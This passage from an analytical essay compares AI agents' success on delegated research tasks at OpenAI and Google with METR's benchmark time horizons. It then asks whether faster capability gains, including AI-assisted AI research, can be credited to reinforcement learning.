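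OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Engineers can test inference code too, so whether a program can score the work isn't the only thing that matters.

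Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI companies' internal data contradict the benchmark trends. Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate their METR-style time horizons, meaning the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

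At a 50% success rate, the gap looks smaller. OpenAI's figure of 46% implies a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest result. Part of that difference comes from how OpenAI and METR measure time. METR's human testers start with little background, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. If an experienced employee needed a third of the testers' time, METR's 27 hours would become nine. The two results also come from different models, and some of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

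Even after generous corrections, models seem to do considerably worse in daily research than on METR's tasks. The larger gap at 80% suggests that they often fail at short tasks too, perhaps because they lack context that a colleague would have. More RL on long, tidy tasks might not help with that. Still, completing almost half of a researcher's multi-hour assignments is useful, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

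### Why better results don't identify RL as the cause

METR tests finished models, which combine the effects of pretraining, RL and everything else the developer did. METR also chooses the software around each model, such as the tools it can use, and adjusts that software to prevent avoidable failures. A longer time horizon could come from any of these.

Automated research is another possible cause of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. RL could still have contributed, because AI agents could have sped up progress by designing better environments or fixing problems in long runs.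 But the faster pace can't be used to measure what extra RL compute achieved.

Models are strongest at coding and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply. RL probably explains part of this pattern, but pretraining on more code would also favour coding, and automatic tests make progress there easier to notice. The cause of gains on hard-to-score work is even less clear. They could come from skills learned through RL on checkable tasks carrying over to judgment, from better base models, or from RL with rubrics that trained the judgment directly.
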